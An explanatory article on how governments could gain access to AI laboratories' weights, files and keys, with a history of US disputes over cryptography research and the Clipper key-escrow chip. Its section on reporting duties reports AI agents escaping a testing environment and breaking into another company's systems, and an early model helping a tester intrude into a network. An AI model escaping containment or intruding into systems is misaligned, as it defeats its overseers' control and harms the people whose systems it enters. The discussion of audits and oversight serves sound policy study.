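# Government access to AI research projects: networks, encryption keys and the destruction of plans

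## What it means for a government to have access to a research project

Government access to a research project is the ability of public officials to see, copy or control technical work that its owners keep private. Officials may get it by requiring a report, reading the project's computer networks, holding the keys to its encrypted files, or ordering the owners to destroy what they have made. Since the 1970s governments have sought such powers over academic research on codes, encrypted telephones and email, plans for nuclear weapons and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Outsiders know little about how companies develop the most advanced AI models, and even less about the models they use only internally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights this gap in the evidence.

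### What an AI project consists of

Imagine a laboratory called Tarn, which employs three hundred people and sells a chatbot that runs on a model named Plover. Tarn is also training a larger model, Heron, which nobody outside the laboratory has heard of, though Tarn's programmers already use an early version. A memo sets out the plan for Heron's training. According to a test report, the early version helped a tester break into a computer network. Twelve of the staff also work on a new training method, which they keep in a paper notebook and on one computer with no network connection.

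Much of Tarn's knowledge is in its people's heads, and much of the rest is in memos, test reports and messages between engineers. Its code includes the programs that run the training, and its training data is the text, images and other examples from which a model learns. Training uses the code and data to produce model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who copies the files containing the weights has the model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the largest models, defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). OpenAI, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, described weights as sequences of numbers in a file or a series of files.

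The files are small for their value and easy to hide. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A large training run is hard to hide. The first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers own their chips and others rent them. Tarn rents, so a second company, the cloud provider, runs the building where Heron is being trained.

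Laboratories also restrict information among their own staff. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI has kept sensitive projects in what staff call tents, where only people admitted to a project may see its code and data or discuss it. It also reported that internal systems have no internet connection unless someone grants one, and that some machines stay off the network. Tarn's twelve researchers work in the same way, so many of their colleagues could not tell an inspector what they do.

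### Encryption and keys

Encryption turns readable data, called plaintext, into scrambled data, called ciphertext, using a secret number called the key. Suppose that one line of Tarn's memo is TRAIN IN MAY and the key is 3. Moving every letter three places forward in the alphabet gives WUDLQ LQ PDB. Anyone who knows the key can move the letters back and read the line. The method is not secret, here or in serious systems, so the protection depends entirely on keeping the key secret. *Protecting Information With Cryptography*, a textbook chapter by Reiher, stresses this rule by printing it in capitals.

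An official who intercepted that line could try all 25 possible shifts in a few minutes. Modern ciphers prevent this by having far more keys. A key of 40 bits (binary digits) has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to search, and every further bit doubles the number. At 128 bits there are about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and no computer can try them all. Someone without the key must then steal it, find a flaw in the software, or capture the data before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. Many systems use a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. An online service may protect its connections to all its users with a single private key.

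Engineers distinguish between data at rest, in transit and in use, as in RAND's guide to securing AI systems, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. Tarn encrypts its disks, which protects the memo at rest, and the link between its offices and the rented data centre, which protects it in transit. Data in use is harder to protect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that running a model requires full access to the weights, the user's question and the answer, and when they wrote in 2025, methods for computing on data that stays encrypted were not yet practical for large models. So while the model runs, Heron's weights are unencrypted somewhere in the cloud provider's building.

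Confidential computing narrows this opening by running the program in a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a design in which the weights stay encrypted in storage and a key server releases the key only to a machine that has proved it is running approved code. The company called this design early research.

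These details determine whom a government can usefully ask for the data. If the cloud provider holds Tarn's keys, an order to the provider may be enough, and Tarn might never hear of it. If Tarn alone holds the keys and uses sealed processors, the provider can hand over only ciphertext. Deleting keys is also a quick way to destroy data. *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, points out that once every copy of a key is gone, every copy of the file becomes unreadable, including backups. It is much harder to prove to an outsider that no copy of the key survives.

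### Forms of access, from a report to a seizure

Governments can gain access to a laboratory like Tarn in several ways, which can be ranked roughly from least to most intrusive. The ranking is approximate because a broad reporting duty can reveal more than an order to hand over one file.

Under a reporting requirement, Tarn itself writes what officials receive. SB 53, in AGORA's copy of the text, requires a large developer to send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, by default every three months. The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may black out trade secrets and details of its security in the documents it publishes. Officials under such a law would learn what Tarn had concluded about the risks of using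 Heron, but they would not see the test report behind that conclusion or learn about the notebook.

A reporting duty could reach further. Under the scheme proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), companies would notify the government before a large training run, describe their security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. The government would then learn of Heron before its training began. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds details of everyday use to what companies would report, such as the share of model-written changes that a human reviews. Even so, whatever falls outside the law's definitions stays hidden. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for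 sharing AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the break-in did not trigger California's reporting duty because the law defines critical incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

When officials can legally compel answers, they choose the subject, and anyone who refuses or lies can be penalized. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a power of this kind over general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do a wide range of tasks. An official who demands every test result for models in training will get the Heron report, but nobody will ask about the notebook without some reason to suspect that it exists. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in illustrates how much depends on who sets the terms. Goyal and colleagues write that three researchers spent six days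 at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Officials can test a model from outside by asking it questions and studying its answers, which auditors call black-box access. This would show whether Heron still helps with break-ins, whatever Tarn claims in its report. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. Black-box access does not show how Tarn trained Heron, or what other models Tarn has. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors should also have access to the model's inner workings, including its weights, and to the documents, code and data behind it. With the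 weights, a tester can mount stronger attacks or retrain the model to bring out abilities that it does not normally show.

How much an inspector gains from seeing inside a model depends on what the inspector wants to find out. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, the number of answers they saw and how much of the tested model's internals they could see. More answers and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access when the task was to measure whether a model treats two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who passes off the model's reply to a different input as the real one. An inspector may therefore be able to measure Heron's error rate without its weights, but would probably need Tarn's weights to check a suspicion that Tarn is faking the evidence.

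A plaintext requirement applies to a project's files rather than its model. It is a legal duty to supply data in readable form, whoever holds the key. Officials name the memo, and Tarn decrypts it and hands it over but keeps the key. The officials see only that memo, and they rely on Tarn to have given them all of it. The duty is harder to meet for a company that has built its product so that only the users hold keys. If the engineers discuss Heron on a messaging service of that sort, the service cannot comply unless it changes its design. Among the options open to legislators, the National Academies distinguish between laws that leave the method to industry and laws that prescribe one.

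Exceptional access is any built-in means for an authorised official to read data that is otherwise protected from everyone but its owner. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring Encryption and Potential Mechanisms for Authorized Government Access to Plaintext* (2016), the cryptographer Matt Blaze defined it in engineering terms as a mechanism that provides plaintext even though the application does not need it. He described it as adding another end point to a system meant to have only the sender and the receiver.

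A key disclosure order requires its recipient to hand over the key itself. If one key protects Tarn's whole file store, officials who wanted the memo can also open the test report, the staff's medical records and the customers' conversations with Plover. Only the order's terms, and the officials' compliance with them, prevent this. The key would not give officials access to the notebook or to any file under a different key. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) describes an order that made an email provider give up the private keys protecting its connections so that the FBI could pursue one user, Edward Snowden.

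Under key escrow, Tarn or the maker of its software deposits a copy of each key with a third party before any investigation exists, and the state collects the copy when it has legal authority. The holder may be the software's maker, an independent company or the government, which planned to hold the keys itself in its Clipper chip scheme of the 1990s. The National Academies describe a way to make abuse harder, in which the holder splits a key into five shares and opening the data takes any three of them. With an escrowed key, officials could read Tarn's stored files without Tarn's help and perhaps without its knowledge. But Tarn can encrypt a file with a key of its own before the escrowed system encrypts it again. Officials would discover that the file was still encrypted only after they had removed the outer layer.

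Standing access to networks lets officials gather information without a separate request each time. With a permanent connection to Tarn's systems, they could watch training jobs start, see which teams exchange files and read any unencrypted traffic. Encrypted traffic would still show them who was in contact and when. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists auditors stationed inside companies, like compliance monitors in finance, and AI systems that would do the same work automatically. The offline computer sends nothing over the network, so to learn what is on it the government would need an auditor with access to the right room, or a spy or whistleblower, both of which the paper also lists.

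In a seizure, officials take the machines and papers, and can get the notebook for the first time if they search the right desk. They can learn little from encrypted disks without the keys. Ordered destruction is the only form of access that need not reveal anything to the government. Tarn deletes Heron's weights and burns the memo, and the government learns only what it checks. Someone could still have a copy of the weights on a drive, and twelve people would remember the method.

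### Purposes and competing interests

Governments give several reasons for wanting access. They want to check developers' safety claims, since a company that tests its own product has an interest in the result. They also want to find undeclared projects. They might need to investigate an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in, where most of the evidence was in the developer's own records. And they want to keep some technology from rivals, which was the aim of the American export limits on encryption.

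Security is also an argument against government access. Someone must guard a store of escrowed keys "essentially in perpetuity", as Blaze put it at the National Academies workshop, and the store is a very attractive target for thieves. Copies of Heron's weights in a government office would pose a similar problem. AI companies most readily object that access could expose their trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that even being able to query a model can let an outsider extract training data or train a competing model on the answers.

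Privacy is a concern for Tarn's customers and staff more than for Tarn. Opponents of exceptional access often argue that it weakens security, because any opening for the police is also an opening for criminals. Monteiro finds this argument too narrow, because cryptographers are trying to design access that criminals could not use, and if they succeed, people will still have to decide whether the state should be able to read the data. Researchers also have an interest in choosing their subjects and publishing their results. In 1977 an official of the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service, warned the organisers of a scientific symposium that holding it would break the rules on arms exports.

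## The US government and academic cryptographers, 1975 to 1982

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society to which he belonged. He gave only his home address, but he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes protecting the government's codes. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Meyer warned that both the society and the speakers at its symposium could be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act.

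The government had cryptography almost to itself until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea behind public and private keys. The NSA accepted that they had worked without classified material. It still regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history that the government released in 2009.

### The export rules and the symposium

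The Act required a licence to export any item on the government's munitions list, or unpublished technical data about it. The list included speech scramblers and cryptographic devices, and the same rules limited exports of encryption products in the 1990s. Meyer's threat depended on a broad reading of "export", under which a researcher would need the government's permission to give a talk to an audience that included foreigners.

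Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought that applying the rules to research was unconstitutional but that only a court could settle the question. Hellman recalled the lawyer saying that the university would defend him and appeal, but "we can't go to jail for you" (SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*). Hellman had wanted his students Steve Pohlig and Ralph Merkle to present the papers they had written with him at the symposium, which met at Cornell University that October. On the lawyer's advice, he gave the talks himself because he had tenure and they did not. The government took no action, and a Senate committee concluded the next year that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

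The legal threat was weaker than it looked. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint (a ban on speech before it happens) on private researchers' cryptographic ideas. Its lawyers added that requiring researchers to submit papers for review might be lawful if the requirement came with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Researchers could not read the opinion until a House subcommittee made it public in 1980. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the fullest record of the dispute, reports that the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, rejected the opinion. He preferred a 1978 appeals court ruling that had upheld the rules in a case about missile parts. The Justice Department replied that blueprints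 for military equipment were different from ideas.

### Pressure through research grants

A government that pays for research can influence it without prosecuting anyone. In June 1975 a researcher with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) told an official there that only the NSA could lawfully fund cryptography. The official, Fred Weingarten, said he would hold up new grants in the field until the NSF's lawyers had checked the claim. This is probably the suspension of funding that Monteiro attributes to pressure from the NSA. The lawyers replied within a week that they could find no such law, and that the NSA's legal office knew of none.

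Two NSA officials visited Weingarten in April 1977 and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. He answered that he had already looked into this, and they said they would have to get a law passed. Weingarten agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals but would not accept secret objections, which he paraphrased as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why." Three weeks later the NSA thanked the foundation for agreeing to consider the "security implications" of grants, and Weingarten's superior wrote in a memo that he had not agreed to this.

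The Senate committee found that the NSA had not pressed the foundation to refuse grants, but the House Committee on Government Operations, which printed the letters and memos, thought they left little doubt about the NSA's intentions. A clearer case came in August 1980, when the foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. Inman called him the next day to say that the NSA wanted to pay for the work. Adleman did not want the money because he feared the agency might try to classify his results and end his funding if he refused.

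The foundation did fund Adleman that December, on conditions that Wallerstein quotes. He had to report any result that might need classification and delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials decided. His colleague Ronald Rivest received a grant the following year, after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had objected to the wording and negotiated a change. In April 1982 President Reagan signed an order under which researchers on federal grants would be the first to judge whether their results needed protection. John Shattuck, a Harvard vice-president quoted by Physics Today, complained that the order appeared to let officials classify a project at any stage.

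### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government a stronger power, but only over people who applied for patents. Patent Office examiners compare each application with lists of sensitive technology from the defence agencies, and show the agencies any that seem to match. If the head of an agency believes disclosure would harm national security and asks for a secrecy order, the Patent Office can question the request but cannot refuse it. In the 1979 fiscal year the office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of these, 200 covered applications, mostly from the government and its contractors, that already carried classification markings.

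A secrecy order withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. In 1980 the maximum penalty for wilful disclosure was a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Each order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. Inventors may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Three appeals got that far between 1958 and 1980, but each time the government lifted the order before the Secretary decided the case. Inventors may also claim compensation, a right the House committee called "more illusory than real". The committee counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders the armed services had requested.

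George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on 21 April 1978 for a cipher device. He first heard of it by telephone, while students waited within earshot. He was also told to name the people who had received his technical report, although the department may have sent it to anyone who asked. At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and two other inventors planned to sell.

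Both cases caused an uproar in the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. The foundation that had filed Davida's application never formally challenged the order. Bremer (1978), in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, credited the university administration's own contacts with getting it lifted. Inman called the Davida order a mistake by middle managers, since the material had already appeared in print. He had approved the Nicolai order himself. His reviewers had disagreed, and he believed the agency should err on the side of national security when in doubt. He then required a board of senior staff to agree to any new request.

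The NSA now accounts for few new secrecy orders, but the total number in force has grown. About 3,500 were in force in the early 1980s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which compiles Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024. The government issued 356 new orders that year, two of them for the NSA. A video, *Your patent sucks*, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025, with 18 new orders on private inventors without government backing. Orders on such inventors look the most open to a First Amendment free-speech challenge, but the Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no inventor who had brought one to court.

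### Inman's appeal and the "born secret" rule

In October 1978 Inman gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director, and in January 1979 he gave a public speech. He wanted a "dialogue" with universities because he thought the government had too little power. The export rules covered only equipment and information closely tied to it, and the government could impose a secrecy order only if an inventor sought a patent. Inman pointed out that Davida could have published the same idea in a journal and the NSA could not have stopped him. He said any new restriction should cover only a central core of critical information, and that the government should have to prove its case before a court and compensate anyone who lost money.

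*Science* reported that he wanted authority like that in the Atomic Energy Act. Under that law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists until officials decide to release it, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Ordinarily, information becomes classified only when an official decides to protect it.

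The rule was tested in 1979, when the government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret". The judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) temporarily barred publication on 9 March and, after a hearing, issued a longer injunction on 26 March. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its right to free speech, but that wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

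Meanwhile, the supposed secret was becoming public. An investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found technical reports on hydrogen bombs on open access at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the government reclassified the reports and closed the library. Physicists at another laboratory wrote to a senator listing public sources for the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers then printed it, according to EBSCO. The government abandoned its case against *The Progressive* once others had published the information, and the magazine's article appeared that November (First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*). No appeals court therefore ruled on whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. One judge had been willing to enforce it against the magazine, which delayed the article by about eight months and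 left the defendants with a legal bill of some $250,000.

### Arguments for and against prior review

Judge Warren's reasoning is also the main argument for reviewing cryptography papers before they appear. A journal cannot take back a paper that turns out to be dangerous, and codes stay in use for a long time. Wallerstein reports that in 1982 the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030, while some machines still in service dated from soon after the Second World War. A new theoretical result could expose weaknesses in machines that the government could not replace quickly. It could also show a foreign government that its own code was breakable, and the NSA would lose a source of intelligence. Inman told the House subcommittee that publications had already caused such losses, but that he could not describe them in public.

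Researchers replied that review would discourage good work. Rivest worried that officials were stretching the definition of cryptography to include basic computer science, such as the study of which computations are hard. Davida told the subcommittee that theory and application were nearly inseparable in his field, because anyone with a microprocessor could turn a published procedure into a working cipher machine. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) recounts that a National Academy of Sciences review in 1982 concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken American technology enough to damage security. It is hard to establish how much research was deterred, since nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write. The Senate committee found no harassment of scientists, but it thought the vagueness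 of the rules was bad for creative work.

Secrecy at home also does little to limit research abroad. Hellman argued that other countries had the expertise to build strong codes and that only poorer countries still lacked them. He cited an estimate by the historian David Kahn that the NSA could read only 4 per cent of the messages it intercepted. Kahn was guessing from outside the agency, and that 4 per cent could have included the most important messages. Hellman also argued that the United States had the most to lose from weak encryption because it relied on computers more than any other country.

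Withholding research from publication can even reveal that it is secret. In 1940 American physicists agreed to stop publishing work on nuclear fission that might help Germany. Two years later a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that the leading physicists in the field no longer appeared in the journals. He inferred that the Americans had made their research secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb.

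Critics also objected that the agency asking for secrecy would judge whether it was needed. The House Committee on Government Operations retold an episode from 1971, when the government was trying to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government's most serious example of the harm publication would do was a decoded North Vietnamese message, which it sent to the judge in a locked briefcase, inside three envelopes. A *Washington Post* reporter then found the same message in a volume of Senate hearings that the government had published three years earlier.

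### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In response to Inman's appeal, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. The group first met in March 1980, and its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. They did not seek security clearances, so they had to take it on trust that publishing cryptography could endanger the country. They accepted this provisionally and voted 7–1 in May to consider a system of prior restraint.

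The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed that authors send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to submit a paper or accept the result. Davida still dissented, fearing that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported that an NSF advisory committee also opposed the plan, calling it a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's purpose.

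In practice the NSA seldom objected. Wallerstein reported in 1982 that it had reviewed about 46 papers and found a security problem in two, and that the agency and the authors resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The figures cover only papers that authors chose to submit, so they do not show what a determined dissenter would have done. The NSA still feared that a "blockbuster" paper containing a radical breakthrough might slip through, and it disliked having journals consider a paper before it had finished its review. Pierce (1984) argued in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the field needed legislation.

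Cryptography was also unusually easy to review. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The agency reading those papers used cryptography every day. Wallerstein thought officials would find it far harder to judge the risk of a single paper in other sciences.

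## The Clipper chip and government-held keys, 1993 to 1996

In 1992 AT&T announced a $1,295 box that encrypted telephone calls. It fitted between the handset and base of an ordinary phone. If both callers had one, the boxes turned their voices into digital data, set up a new shared key for that call and encrypted the data with DES, a government-approved cipher with a 56-bit key. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalled that in practice nobody could eavesdrop on such a call, legally or illegally. He was working at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time.

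The NSA had negotiated with academic cryptographers over individual papers, but could not do the same with everyone who might buy a telephone. It briefed President-elect Clinton's team and alerted the FBI. According to Monteiro, the FBI argued internally that communications that could not be read even with a warrant were illegal, and prepared a memorandum to AT&T citing civil and criminal penalties. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study by Jarvis and Martin from Royal Holloway, University of London, quotes a classified 1992 FBI report that favoured banning any encryption police could not decrypt in real time.

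The NSA's milder plan prevailed. The agency designed a replacement chip, called Clipper, with a stronger cipher and a built-in way for the government to decrypt calls. AT&T agreed to use Clipper and recalled the DES models, and the government promised to buy many of the new ones. The Justice Department alone bought 9,000, at about $1,000 each. The White House announced the chip on 16 April 1993. In February 1994 the government adopted the design as a federal standard, which was voluntary even for federal agencies.

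### Export limits on encryption

No American law stopped people from using strong encryption within the United States, so the government influenced manufacturers mainly through export licences. Encryption was still on the munitions list that Joseph Meyer had invoked in 1977, and companies needed the State Department's permission to sell it abroad. In practice officials did not allow exports with keys longer than 40 bits. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, and an 80-bit key, the length Clipper used, has about a trillion times as many.

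The export limits also weakened products inside the United States, because making two versions was expensive and manufacturers often sold Americans the weak one. Some of the damage outlasted the rules. At the National Academies workshop in 2016, Daniel Kahn Gillmor said that the weak ciphers engineers had added in the 1990s to satisfy the export regulations were still harming web security.

With Clipper, manufacturers could sell a product with an 80-bit key to most foreign customers after an initial review, provided that the American government could obtain the key.

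### The chip and its keys

*Key Escrowing Today* (September 1994), by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, gives the most detailed public description of the system. Neither author was neutral, since Smid managed the programme and Denning, a computer scientist, had reviewed it for the government and defended it in public.

Each chip contained a secret cipher called Skipjack, designed by the NSA, along with a serial number, an 80-bit unit key of its own and an 80-bit family key that was the same in every chip. The two telephones agreed on a separate 80-bit session key for each call and used it, rather than the unit keys, to encrypt both directions. Before the callers could talk, each chip had to send the other a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF.

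| Part of the LEAF | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The session key, encrypted with the sender's unit key | 80 bits | Opens the call |
| The sender's serial number | 32 bits | Shows police which unit key to request |
| A checksum | 16 bits | Exposes a false or altered LEAF |

The chip encrypted the whole block a second time with the family key. Police had the family key, so they could remove this outer layer and read the serial number, but they still needed the unit key to get the session key.

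A checksum is a short number calculated from other data, and it will usually no longer match if anyone changes the data. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had a LEAF with a valid checksum. This was its only test, because without the sender's unit key it could not check whether the first 80 bits contained the session key.

The government split every unit key into two shares, one held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department, and the other by a division of the Treasury. Each share was as long as the key. Suppose the key is 1011. A computer picks four random bits, say 0110, for the first agency. It compares them with the key and writes 1 wherever the two differ and 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101 for the second agency. Comparing 0110 with 1101 in the same way gives 1011 again. Someone who steals only one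 share learns nothing about the key, because every four-bit key is still possible. If the designers had instead cut the 80-bit key in half, a thief with one half would have had only 40 bits left to guess.

Denning and Smid describe the precautions taken when the chips were programmed. Officers from both agencies watched in a secure room, and if one had to leave, everyone left. The computer encrypted the shares with a key to which each agency had contributed, so neither could read even its own share alone, and then copied them to floppy disks. The officers carried the disks away in numbered, tamper-evident packages and kept them in safes that took two people to open.

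### From a court order to a readable call

A wiretap on a Clipper telephone would have gone as follows.

1. A court authorises the wiretap, and the telephone company connects the suspect's line to a police monitoring site.
2. Agents suspect that a call is encrypted and pass it through a special computer. The computer removes the outer layer of the LEAF with the family key and displays the chip's serial number.
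3. The agents send both escrow agencies the serial number and a certificate stating the legal authority for the wiretap and how long it lasts. A government lawyer confirms that the authority exists.
4. Two officers from each agency take that chip's share from the safe and carry it to the monitoring site on a disk.
5. The computer combines the shares into the unit key, uses that to decrypt the session key, and uses the session key to decrypt the call. One chip's unit key is enough to hear both speakers.
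6. By the time the court order expires, the agents must erase the unit key and send both agencies confirmation. If no confirmation arrives, the agencies alert the Justice Department.

The agents could also decrypt any calls they had recorded while waiting for the key. The suspect would normally learn of the wiretap only after it ended. The government planned to replace the couriers with electronic transfers and to deliver keys within two hours. When Denning and Smid wrote, the agencies had not yet released a key for a real investigation.

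### The government's case and the value of split custody

Clinton administration officials told the National Academies that they had seen three options. They could do nothing and let encryption gradually defeat wiretaps, promote weak encryption that would leave everyone's secrets exposed, or promote strong encryption with escrowed keys. They chose escrow because it seemed to protect people from criminals and foreign spies while still letting the police wiretap criminals. Most Americans then had almost no protection on their telephones, so a Clipper user would have gained privacy against everyone except an official with a warrant. The police would still have needed the same legal authority as for any other wiretap.

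The NSA kept the Skipjack cipher secret so that no one could build a telephone that used it without the escrow. The government let five outside experts examine Skipjack, and they found no hidden weakness.

Critics doubted that criminals would buy a telephone that the government had said it could tap. Officials hoped that escrowed products would become cheap and common enough to crowd out the alternatives, although a careful criminal could still have bought one of those. In its response to public comments, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) says only that the administration had chosen to encourage the widespread use of escrowed products.

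Split custody protected against a burglar or a corrupt official at one agency, but the whole unit key existed on one computer while the chip was being programmed. NIST conceded that the chip's designers had not set out to require two-party control, so the protection at that stage depended on procedures. The unit key also stayed the same for the life of the chip, so an official who secretly kept a copy could have decrypted any recorded call the chip ever encrypted. When a company raised this problem, NIST replied that procedures would control the use of the key and that later chips might include technical controls.

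Both escrow agencies also answered to the president, so dividing a key between them did little to stop the government from misusing it. Ten industry organisations and 199 individuals told NIST that the system might infringe people's rights, and some said that the government could not be an independent holder of keys. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the free encryption program PGP, told the Senate in 1996 that he worried less about the officials then in office than about a future government that might use the same equipment to watch its opponents.

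The harm officials predicted was slow to appear. Blaze noted in 2011 that police had encountered encryption in six of the previous year's 3,194 reported wiretaps, and that it had never stopped them from getting the evidence. Those figures leave out locked devices and any wiretaps that police did not attempt because they expected encryption. They also predate 2014, when Apple and WhatsApp began encrypting their users' data by default.

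### Matt Blaze and the 16-bit checksum

Blaze found Clipper's best-known flaw using a prototype card from the NSA. The agency had invited him to its headquarters and given him the card after he and a colleague published a fair-minded summary of an NSA briefing. The card encrypted email and computer files, and it contained Capstone, a more advanced relative of Clipper with the same escrow system. Blaze wanted to find out what stopped a user from encrypting with Skipjack while sending police a useless LEAF.

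The chip checked whether a LEAF was valid only by its 16-bit checksum. Such a checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random block of 128 bits has one chance in 65,536 of passing. A user could submit random blocks to their own card until it accepted one, which would take 65,536 tries on average, and send that block with the message. The recipient's chip would accept it too. Police who removed the outer layer of encryption would find a meaningless serial number and no usable session key.

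Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, measured 38 milliseconds per try, so a search would take about 42 minutes on average. Sixty cards searching in parallel would need less than 45 seconds. Each extra bit in the checksum would have doubled the work, and at 32 bits one card would have needed about five years.

Two people who both wanted to avoid the escrow did not have to search. Each could have their own chip generate a LEAF and feed it back to that chip, without sending it to the other person. The search let one person cheat alone while communicating with somebody who was using the system honestly.

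The finding threatened wiretaps without making users' secrets less safe. Blaze wrote that his methods did not let an attacker read encrypted traffic or tamper with signed messages, and that in one sense they made users safer by removing the LEAF as a point of attack. Monteiro, citing the National Academies' 2018 study, reports that nobody ever found a flaw in Clipper that exposed encrypted data. Frankel and Yung described further attacks on Clipper and on rival escrow designs in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*.

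The *New York Times* put Blaze's discovery at the top of its front page on 2 June 1994. NIST replied that the designers had known about the weakness. Ferguson (1994) forwarded the reply to a mailing list of privacy activists in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. According to NIST, manufacturers had at first opposed any checksum, because an error on a noisy line could stop a call from connecting. They accepted one on condition that the LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 of those bits and the serial number 32, which left 16 for the checksum.

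NIST also quoted Blaze's statement, from a draft of his paper, that the search took too long to be useful for telephone calls. AT&T's device had no connection for testing blocks, and it timed out if a valid LEAF did not arrive quickly. Email and stored files were more exposed, since a delay there might go unnoticed. The NSA planned to make later cards lock up after too many false LEAFs, but Blaze warned that a saboteur could then disable someone's card by sending it noise. He suggested instead putting only 64 bits of the encrypted session key in the LEAF and using the other 16 to lengthen the checksum. Police could find the missing bits by trial in a few seconds.

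### Why key escrow failed

Clipper sold badly. By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its telephone devices, some of them without the chip, and the Justice Department's order accounted for a large share. No other company brought out a full product based on the system. In July 1996 the government proposed that private companies could hold the keys instead, and it began to use the term "key recovery". That October it offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery. Licences would last six months, and companies that made no progress could lose them. The policy had failed by about the end of 1997.

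The policy lasted another three years after Blaze's very public discovery, so the dates do not fit the explanation that the discovery ended it. Blaze told the National Academies workshop that the flaw was comparatively minor and that the designers could have patched it. Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people who had been involved on either side, and none named the discovery as the decisive cause.

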